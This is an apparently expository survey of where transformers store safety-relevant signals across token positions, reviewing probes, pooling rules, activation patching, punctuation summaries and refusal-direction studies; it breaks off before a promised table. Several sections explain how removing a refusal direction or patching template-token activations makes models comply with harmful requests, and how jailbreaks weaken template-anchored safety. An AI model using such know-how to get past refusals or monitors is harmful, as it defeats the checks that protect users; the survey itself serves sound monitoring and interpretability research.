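# Where across token positions safety-relevant information is stored in transformers

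## What a token position can hold and how it is read

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a separate internal state for each token it reads or writes. Some of these states hold safety-relevant information, such as whether a request is harmful or whether an answer is a lie. Developers want to read that information directly because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer, and because running the model already produces the states. They have to choose which positions to read, since a conversation can contain thousands of tokens. A monitor that reads only the last position works only if the relevant information is available there.

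Experiments have to settle most of that question. The design of the transformer settles some of it in advance.

### How information moves between positions

The model first maps each token to a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and researchers call the vector at one layer and one position an activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the design of the Llama models, which many other open models follow. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to a running vector at every position, the residual stream:

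$$h_t^{(i+1)} = h_t^{(i)} + F_i\big(\tilde h_1^{(i)}, \dots, \tilde h_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(i)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ before block $i$, and the tilde marks a copy rescaled to a fixed length. The feed-forward block uses only the vector at its own position. Attention is the one place where information crosses from one position to another. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position, compares the query at position $t$ with the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

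$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sums stop at $t$ because the causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. In the first layer, position $t$ therefore draws only on tokens 1 to $t$. If this holds for all positions at one layer, it also holds at the next, so it holds at every layer. A position thus contains information only from its own token and earlier ones.

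Hugging Face's *cache explanation* says that later text never changes a token's representation once the model has processed it, so software can store the token's keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes how, during generation, the model typically computes queries only for the newest token and uses them to attend to the keys and values of everything before it. The newest token's representation starts as its own embedding, and any other information about the conversation reaches it through the cache.

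*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a newer model design with three linear-attention layers for each layer of ordinary attention. The linear layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state and keep no separate entry for each position. The causal argument still applies, but later tokens can look up a particular earlier position only in the ordinary attention layers.

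### One prompt, token by token

A chat reaches the model as a single sequence too. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into tokens and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. This fixed formatting is called the chat template, and it can differ even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. The table below shows the request "How do I make a bomb?" in the Llama 3 format from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, with no system message.

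| Position | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the text | template |
| 2 | marker that opens a speaker label | template |
| 3 | user | template |
| 4 | marker that closes the label | template |
| 5 | blank line | template |
| 6 | How | message |
| 7 | do | message |
| 8 | I | message |
| 9 | make | message |
| 10 | a | message |
| 11 | bomb | message |
| 12 | ? | message |
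| 13 | marker that ends the turn | turn boundary |
| 14 | marker that opens a speaker label | turn boundary |
| 15 | assistant | turn boundary |
| 16 | marker that closes the label | turn boundary |
| 17 | blank line | turn boundary |

The turn boundary is the run of template tokens between the user's message and the reply. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* focuses on two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which here are 12 and 17. Delimiter tokens separate parts of a text, and here they include the question mark, the blank lines and the template markers. A filler token is a dot or counting number that is placed before an answer and gives no information about the task, though Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, show that large models can compute at such positions.

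Replacing "bomb" with "cake" leaves the activations at positions 1 to 10 unchanged at every layer, so no detector reading only those positions could tell the two requests apart. From position 11 onwards the activations can differ, including at the five boundary tokens, whose text is the same in every chat.

Detector builders often leave out template tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that these tokens made up 53% of a training row in their data on high-stakes requests. They excluded them, reasoning that the template is identical in both classes and was diluting the signal. The text is identical, and so are the activations at template tokens before the message. But template tokens after the message can carry a summary of it, and leaving them out discards that summary.

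The same study shows that identical text can have different internal states. In its training pairs for deception, the system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other, and the assistant then begins the same true statement about Pluto in both. The detector uses only the seven tokens of that statement, so any difference it detects must have reached them from the system prompt through attention.

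### Two routes from a harmful word to the reply

The model picks its first reply token from the final activation at position 17, so "bomb" at position 11 can influence that choice only through position 17. Position 17 can attend to position 11 directly, or to a position in between that has already attended to it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) says this is why the last position can represent the whole prompt, since its vector combines information from everything before it, weighted by attention.

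The second route starts at position 18, which holds the first reply token. Suppose that token is "I", which could begin "I can't help with that" or "I would start with". The model computes a query at position 18 that attends directly to the key and value stored at position 11, so the second reply token can depend on "bomb" even if position 17 carries nothing about harm. In that case, a detector at position 17 would find nothing even though the model would refuse. The last prompt token can draw on everything before it, but the architecture doesn't force it to copy that information, since each reply token can attend to the earlier tokens directly.

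Information can also reach the answer position through intermediate positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question in models that answer questions about images. When the question came last, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The paper attributes part of the remaining accuracy to relay tokens, such as the punctuation after the question, which had already copied some of the question's content in earlier layers. Much of the information can also collect at the last token. *All for One* (2025) finds that models solve short sums there, using information transferred from the other tokens. Refusals may work differently, because a refusal can take shape over several words, while an arithmetic prompt requires an immediate answer.

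A later position can use information from an earlier one only in attention blocks that come after that information is added. The last feed-forward block runs after all attention has finished, so what it adds at positions 1 to 16 cannot affect the reply. The model would use it only to predict the next token of the prompt, which the user has already written.

### Ways to read and to intervene

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In its simplest form it multiplies an activation $x_j$ by a learned vector $w$ to get a score. There are many positions and the monitor needs one verdict, so a pooling rule has to combine them. With $n$ positions, and following the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the basic rules are:

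$$f_{\text{last}} = w^\top x_n, \qquad f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j, \qquad f_{\text{max}} = \max_{j}\, w^\top x_j$$

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q^\top x_j)\; v^\top x_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(q^\top x_j)}$$

Attention pooling uses two vectors learned in training: $v$ scores each position, and $q$ determines how much that position counts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares this and other ways of combining the scores, including averaging over a sliding window.

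The choice of pooling method can decide the outcome. If position 11 in the example scores 10 and every other position scores 0, last-token pooling returns 0, mean pooling 0.6 and max pooling 10. Attention pooling returns about 7.7 if $q^\top x_j$ is 4 at position 11 and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling is sensitive to a single high score, so one stray high score in a harmless text can trigger a false alarm. Some studies also pool vectors before scoring them, which gives the same result for a linear probe with mean pooling but not with max pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, so the resulting vector may not match the vector at any actual position.

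Studies usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine the threshold that a deployed monitor needs. A threshold that works on the training data can misclassify other text even when AUROC stays high.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer. The output layer normally turns the final activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary, so applying it earlier shows which words already score highest at that point.

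Other methods change the activations and observe how the output changes. Ablation overwrites activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, or blocks attention between chosen positions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend activation patching as a more controlled procedure. It saves activations from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another prompt that differs in a single respect, as the "bomb" and "cake" prompts do. Path patching limits the effect of the inserted activation to one chosen downstream component. A researcher could use it to test the direct path from position 11 to position 18 separately from the path through position 17.

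Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, often the difference between the average activation with a behaviour and the average without it. Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that one unit equals that difference, and add them at every position, as is common. Steering at every position can show that a direction affects behaviour, but it gives little evidence of where in the text the model normally stores the information.

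### Decodable, used, sufficient, necessary

If a probe at position 17 separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, harmfulness is decodable at that position. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this shows little about the model's own computation, because something earlier in the network may drive both the activation and the refusal. In an extreme case, a probe might well decode harmfulness from the output of the last feed-forward block at position 12, even though the reply cannot depend on that output.

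To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see the behaviour change. Patching can then test two stronger claims. If inserting the position 17 activations from the "bomb" run into the "cake" run makes the model refuse to explain how to make a cake, the information at 17 is sufficient for refusal. If inserting the "cake" activations into the "bomb" run removes the refusal, the information there was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and they warn that the two can give different results.

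If either of the two routes is enough to produce a refusal, replacing position 17 in the "bomb" run (noising) changes little, because later tokens still attend to position 11. A researcher who ran only that test would conclude that position 17 does not matter, although denoising would show that it can trigger a refusal by itself. If the model needs both routes, noising breaks the refusal and denoising has no effect. Models can also compensate for ablation, so a component with a small ablation effect may ordinarily play a large role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's effect.

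The final activation at position 17 determines the probabilities of the first reply token, so patching it at the last layer must transfer that token, whatever the model does with harmfulness elsewhere. Because this positive result is guaranteed, testing for sufficiency is informative only at earlier layers or when researchers score the whole reply.

Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard for necessity. In their view, an average effect over many prompts does not show that a particular reply would have been different without the component, but testing in both directions is a practical step towards showing it. It is safest to call a component "necessary" only relative to the prompts tested and the activations inserted. Looser usage is common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method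 supported.

### Large activations with little content

The size of a position's activations is not a reliable guide to its importance. In many models the largest ones, called massive activations, occur at the first token and at some delimiters, where a few coordinates exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. At the first position, they hardly depend on which token is there. Sun and colleagues tested nearly every vocabulary item at the first position of seven models, and in each model more than 98% of the items produced massive activations.

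One explanation for the activation spike at the first position is that the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention there reduces to a fixed linear map. This map pushes the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears at block 4 of 64 and block 62 cancels it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes how widely this account holds and traces the spikes to a single input channel. On either account, the first position contains nothing about the request. When it holds the fixed marker that opens the text, its activations are the same in every conversation.

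Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, even though the causal mask prevents it from taking in the rest of the prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that attracts disproportionate attention while carrying little meaning. Sinks and massive activations often coincide but can occur separately. When Sun and colleagues added a further rescaling step to a model they trained, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. A common interpretation is that a head attends to the sink when it has nothing relevant to collect. *All for One* reports that blocking attention to the first token devastated performance, so a model can depend on a position that holds no information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) treats this as wasted capacity and relaxes the causal mask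 for the first token at one layer so that it can take in the prompt.

Delimiters are harder to judge because they come after content and can attend to it. Sun and colleagues find that delimiters with massive activations attend mostly to themselves in early layers, and so behave much like a first token. The rescaling before each block then divides every coordinate by the length of the whole vector. The massive activations account for nearly all of that length, so the ordinary coordinates come out close to zero, and attention receives close to one constant vector from these positions. The smaller coordinates can still differ in the residual stream, so a probe there might decode information that the middle layers barely pass on. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that sinks that appear later in a text and depend on the data play a more active role, tagging the tokens that attend to them. A large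 activation at a comma or a template marker is consistent with both accounts.

The spikes can also mislead a pooled probe. A coordinate of 3,818 at the first position adds about 225 to the mean over 17 positions and about 4 to the mean over 1,000, so a probe that gives that coordinate any weight will partly measure the length of the prompt. The first position holds no information about the request, so dropping it from the mean loses nothing useful. Dropping the delimiters as well might lose some information, depending on what the model has stored there.

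## Ablation and patching studies of punctuation and other boundary tokens

A model could use a comma or full stop to store a summary for later tokens, because a punctuation token can attend to the text before it. Researchers have looked for such summaries by deleting minor tokens from the text, removing these tokens' activations while leaving the text unchanged, and swapping their activations between prompts.

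### Early findings on words and sentiment

Information gathers at the end of a unit even within a single word. Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is close in meaning to the word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover a token and its neighbours from the activation at one position. Accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They propose that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word. The probes, trained on two Llama models, show that the pieces became harder to decode, but they don't test what the model uses. If they are right about the overwriting, a detector is most likely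 to recognise a dangerous chemical at the last token of its name.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found a similar pattern across whole clauses and did test whether the model uses it. The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off at "John feels very". The researchers then patched in attention values from a story with the preferences reversed. Patching the whole phrase stating each preference, including the comma, reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 75%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

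They froze the attention patterns during this test so that the model could not attend less to the altered commas. The result therefore shows what the commas contribute in normal operation, but not how well the model could manage without them. The relative effect of punctuation also grew with distance. Patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase before it when no extra text followed the preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed. Models might depend on such summaries even more in longer conversations, but this test covered only a short distance and a small model, Pythia 2.8B.

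Tigges and colleagues took real film reviews that the model had classified correctly and removed only the direction in the activations that encodes sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. The margin between the two answers fell by 71% when they removed the direction at every token and by 18%, about a quarter as much, when they removed it only at commas.

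### Deleting tokens from the text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much context each kind of token carries. They take the activations at token $i$ from all layers and combine them into one vector $e_i$ with a small trained network. A trainable copy of the model then tries to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. The score is the reconstruction loss:

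$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A low score means that much of the earlier text can be recovered from the token. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores, and nouns had some of the highest.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies a stricter test to full stops in seven models. A trained decoder receives the activation of one full stop at one layer and must reproduce the preceding sentence word for word. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% for complex sentences. Both studies use a newly trained decoder to read the activations, so the results do not show that the model itself reads the text from them, as the 2026 paper points out.

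Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether minor tokens, such as stopwords (common function words like "the" and "and"), matter for performance by deleting them from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Benchmark and model | Full text | No punctuation | No articles | No stopwords | No stopwords or punctuation | Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete |
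|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.386 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.377 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.359 | 0.350 | 0.392 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.351 | 0.403 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.346 |
| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.387 |
| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.368 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
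| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.331 | 0.307 | 0.360 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.308 |

Deleting all punctuation, including commas, lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. Deleting stopwords usually lowered them more. Deleting articles did not change Llama 3 8B's score on BABILong.

Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret these losses as a sign that models store context in minor tokens. But deletion also changes the input. A question without "and" or "in" may mean something else, and text without function words differs from most of the model's training text. To address this, the last column uses GPT-4o to delete only words and marks whose removal would leave the meaning intact. Accuracy still fell, but for Mistral and Qwen on BABILong, this cautious deletion lowered it slightly more than deleting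 every stopword and punctuation mark. Lost storage cannot easily explain that, because the cautious deletion should leave more of the storage tokens in place.

### Removing the activations and keeping the text

A cleaner test leaves the text intact and limits which earlier tokens later ones can attend to. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does this to save memory. It lets each token in Llama 3 8B attend only to the first three tokens, the 256 nearest tokens, and all earlier separators such as commas, full stops and newlines. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.2%, against 77.8% with the full KV cache. Without the separators, accuracy fell to 69.7%, and widening the window of nearby tokens to use the freed cache space raised it only to 70.9%. On MMLU, the model scored 64.7% with separators and 65.7% with the full cache.

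This experiment suggests that separators supply content, which attention weights alone would not show because attention sinks also attract heavy attention. The first tokens, which are the usual sinks, stayed available in every condition, and Chen and colleagues found that keeping tokens at fixed intervals worked significantly worse than keeping separators. The separators may have carried the gist of the prompt's examples more than the details of the question, because each GSM8K prompt began with eight worked examples and the problem itself probably fell within the 256 nearest tokens.

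Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested the necessity and sufficiency of punctuation activations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test necessity, they set only the activations of full stops and question marks at one layer to zero. To test sufficiency, they kept only those activations and set all the others to zero.

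In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in layers 7 to 11, the last five of twelve. In DeepSeek, it was both only in the first layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but never both necessary and sufficient in the same layer.

The GPT-2 result partly reflects where the model produces its answer. The question mark alone was enough in those five layers, even when the researchers zeroed every other position after the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so GPT-2 must have produced its answer at the question mark, and both tests were bound to succeed at that layer. The more informative finding is that the question mark already held all the information needed for the answer by layer 7.

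Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their context windows or because Gemma was trained by distillation, that is, on another model's outputs. The first explanation fits poorly with their own figures, in which DeepSeek has a longer window than Gemma. The fine-tuning method could also matter, since they updated all of GPT-2's parameters but used LoRA, a lighter method, for the other two models. So could a difference in the token at which each model produces its answer.

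Zeroing is also a harsh intervention. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the researchers zeroed every token except the question mark. It fell as they restored more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops zeroed. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark's information. "Sufficient" here therefore means sufficient when nearly all other tokens are zeroed, which never happens in ordinary use.

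Swapping activations between prompts is a milder intervention than ablating them. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, answers matched the swapped-in sentence about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. The effect was also largest at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

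### Swapping activations between prompts

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patching on prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", which the model has to complete with a truth value. They changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then restored activations from the original run one position at a time and measured how far the answer moved back. The effect was concentrated at the truth value that ends each fact in the early layers, at the token that closes the expression in the middle layers, and at the last token of the query in the late layers. Restoring activations at other tokens had almost no effect. The pattern held in two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

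Two of these peaks are unsurprising, because the truth value is the word that changed and the last token of the query is where the model produces its answer. The closing token of the expression is better evidence, since it is the same in both prompts and its activations can differ only because of what it took in through attention. When the researchers put the expression before the facts, the causal mask ruled out any effect at that token, but the other two peaks remained.

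The summaries did not fully replace the original words. On two-step inference problems, the truth values in the facts still influenced the answer in late layers, and their influence was generally larger for the logical rules that the models found harder. The study covers only short symbolic prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions, which were about 75% of prompts for Qwen3 but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

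Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed result for a single punctuation mark, the comma, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside each heart. The model writes a list such as "E, U, P, A" and has to keep track of which panels it has covered. At every comma, it recomputes its place from the letters already written. It cannot transfer a running tally from comma to comma for long, because each transfer uses at least one layer.

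To find out what the comma stores, the researchers copied its activation from a run in which the model had answered with panels 2 and 4. They patched it into a second run, which had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and in which the model had not yet written anything. If the comma stored a count of two answers, the model would skip two hearts and start at panel 3. If it stored the set of finished panels, the model would start at panel 1. If it stored a position in the strip, "done up to panel 4", the model would start at panel 6. With the patch at layer 20 of 36, the model started at panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. With the patch at layers 13 to 18, it mostly started at panel 3. The comma therefore carried a count in the middle layers and a position in the strip a few layers later, so a probe trained on one of those layers could miss what the other holds.

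Gandikota and colleagues then blocked attention in ordinary runs. When the comma could not attend to the letter just written, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon before the list left 99.8% of answers unchanged. On ordinary photographs, when the comma could not attend to an object the model had already described, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

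A related test in the same study shows that blocking only one route can be misleading. Information about where the last letter came from can reach the comma through that letter's token or directly from the image. Blocking the letter token's access to the image left 91.4% of answers intact, and blocking the comma's access left 98.6% intact, but blocking both left only 18.2%.

The effect also varied with model size. When the comma could not attend to the last letter, the 32-billion-parameter version repeated itself in 100% of cases and the 4-billion version in 41.6%. The 2-billion version did so in only 6.3% of cases and mostly failed in other ways.

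### From neutral tasks to safety

None of these experiments used harmful requests or deceptive answers. The closest link is in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which cites earlier work by Marks and Tegmark that found truth judgements at punctuation marks. Tigges and colleagues hope their tools will one day help detect deception, but they did not test this. An equivalent experiment on harmfulness would replace the activations at the full stop after a harmful sentence with those from a harmless sentence and check whether the model still refuses.

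A summary may matter there, because harmfulness often depends on how words combine. "How do I stop someone poisoning a well?" and "How do I poison a well so that no one can stop me?" share most of their important words. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, editing the activations at a word's own position was nearly enough to make the model respond as if the prompt contained a different word. Making it respond as if a word played a different role, such as describing the subject instead of the object, also required edits at other positions, and success dropped substantially without them. A detector that reads each word separately may therefore find "poison" but miss who is doing what. However, these were grammar, logic and coding tasks, and the edits covered many later tokens, so they do not isolate the effect of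 punctuation.

Reading only punctuation would also be a mistake, because a user can leave it out. Llama 3 8B lost just one point on MMLU when Razzhigaev and colleagues removed all punctuation. The model evidently could interpret most of the questions without those tokens, but a monitor restricted to them would have had nothing to read. Reading both punctuation and words is safer than relying on either alone.

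Because GPT-2 and Gemma gave different results, developers also cannot choose token positions for one model from results on another. They would have to repeat the test on the model they deploy, at the layer their probe reads. For chat models, the obvious place to test first is the turn boundary, where researchers have intervened on refusal directly.

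## Steering and patching studies of harmfulness and refusal at the end of the prompt

The first major result on refusal was about a direction in activation space, and token position entered it only as a setting to choose. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer $l$ and each turn-boundary position $i$, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

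$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and position, so a 32-layer model with the five boundary tokens of the Llama 3 format has 160 candidates. The researchers tested each candidate on separate prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else.

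Removing the chosen direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The result is weak evidence of where in the text refusal is stored. They considered only boundary positions, without comparing them with the words of the request, and they removed or added the direction at every position. The meaning of the direction is also unclear, because the harmful instructions in the training prompts were the ones that the models refuse. The difference in means could represent "this request is harmful", "the reply will be a refusal", or a mixture of the two.

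### Harmfulness at the last word, refusal at the last template token

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* uses the model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The researchers first removed the template tokens after the instruction and found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. They therefore compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt (positions 12 and 17 in the bomb example).

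They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups that the model handled correctly define two clusters, with average activations $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}$. One version of their measure compares an activation $h$ with both:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

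A higher score means that the activation is closer to those of refused harmful requests. The informative cases are the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless requests that it refused, because only in these cases do harmfulness and refusal differ.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last token of the instruction | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
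| Harmless, but the model refused it | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction thus group by harmfulness, and activations at the end of the template group by whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers also checked every other boundary token and the two tokens before the end of the instruction, averaging over the middle layers. Both kinds of mistake fell on the correct side in every model only at the last token of the instruction. Earlier tokens may fail because the request isn't complete when the model processes them. It is more surprising that the boundary tokens fail, since they come after the whole request and could have copied information about its harmfulness.

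The researchers note that clustering alone can't rule out that the last template token also encodes harmfulness, and that the model accepts some harmful requests because it misclassifies them there. They tested this by steering Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with a harmfulness direction, computed from activations at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction, computed from activations at the end of the template. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two should have opposite effects.

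*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tests the two directions by asking the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and either adding the refusal direction or subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". This suggests that the refusal vector was not simply too weak to change the answer about the cake. The refusal direction evidently pushes the model towards a negative reply whether or not the request is harmful. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

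A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the name "refusal" is mainly functional, since the direction elicits words with a refusing meaning, which vary with context. The signal at the last template token is therefore shallower than its name suggests, and may be closer to a plan for the first few words than to a judgement that the model should not help.

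The steering tests show what each direction does, but the claim about position rests on the clustering. Together they are good evidence that a detector of harmful requests should use activations from the end of the instruction. The researchers built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. On requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. Their accuracy was closer on other kinds of jailbreak. The harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

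Still, a detector that misses a quarter of persuasive requests is far from sufficient on its own. The harmfulness direction also varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A harmfulness probe trained on requests about weapons might therefore do worse on fraud, so its training data would need to cover every category the monitor has to catch.

### Decisions that depend on the template

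The last template token could get information about the request directly or through the boundary tokens in between. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, measured both routes in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens, so the positions lined up.

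They first measured how the last template token divides its attention between the request and the template. On harmful requests, many heads shifted their attention from the request to the template. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but to the template word "assistant" in a harmful request of the same length. Such shifts are weak evidence on their own because of attention sinks.

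The patching experiment provides stronger evidence. Leong and colleagues scored how likely the model was to comply by projecting the final activation at the last template token onto a direction computed from harmless and harmful requests. This score separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. They then ran a harmful request and replaced the stored attention values in one region with those from its paired harmless request. In the bomb example, the regions are the message (positions 6 to 12) and the boundary tokens before the last (13 to 16). They did not patch the last token, position 17, because that would have changed the score directly. They ranked the attention heads by importance, patched them cumulatively, and expressed the effect as a share of the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

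Patching a small number of heads at the boundary tokens moved the score a long way towards compliance. Patching the message had much less effect, and in most models the gap remained large as more heads were patched. The message may still be important, because patching it didn't remove the information that the boundary tokens had already received from it. The experiment therefore compares two routes by which the same information reaches the last token, and most of it evidently arrives through the boundary tokens rather than directly from the message.

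The score covers only the start of the reply, and later reply tokens can still attend directly to "bomb". Leong and colleagues therefore kept the boundary tokens patched throughout the model's answer and left the request unchanged. The models complied with harmful requests about as often as under specialised jailbreak attacks, and the two Llama 3 models complied notably more often. Direct access to the harmful words was often not enough to restore refusal. However, the inserted values came from harmless requests, so they may have added a signal to comply as well as removing a signal of harm. A clean test would insert values that carry neither signal.

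Leong and colleagues call this dependence template-anchored safety alignment, and they see it as a shortcut that attackers exploit. In Llama 3 8B, successful attacks lowered the share of boundary activations that a probe classified as harmful, at every boundary position. In failed attacks, the share also started low at the last few positions, but it rose sharply in the middle layers. Leong and colleagues describe the drop in successful attacks as a loss of information about harmfulness. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* suggests instead that the probe detects that the model is about to comply, because a difference in means at these positions would mostly track refusal. The harmfulness of the request might then still be decodable at the last token before the template.

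Their remedy is to detach the decision from the template. Middle-layer probes that they trained on the last template token, such as one from layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, also classified harmful replies fairly accurately at the first 50 reply positions. So they ran the probe on every reply token and, whenever its score passed a threshold, added its direction to the activation to trigger a refusal. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

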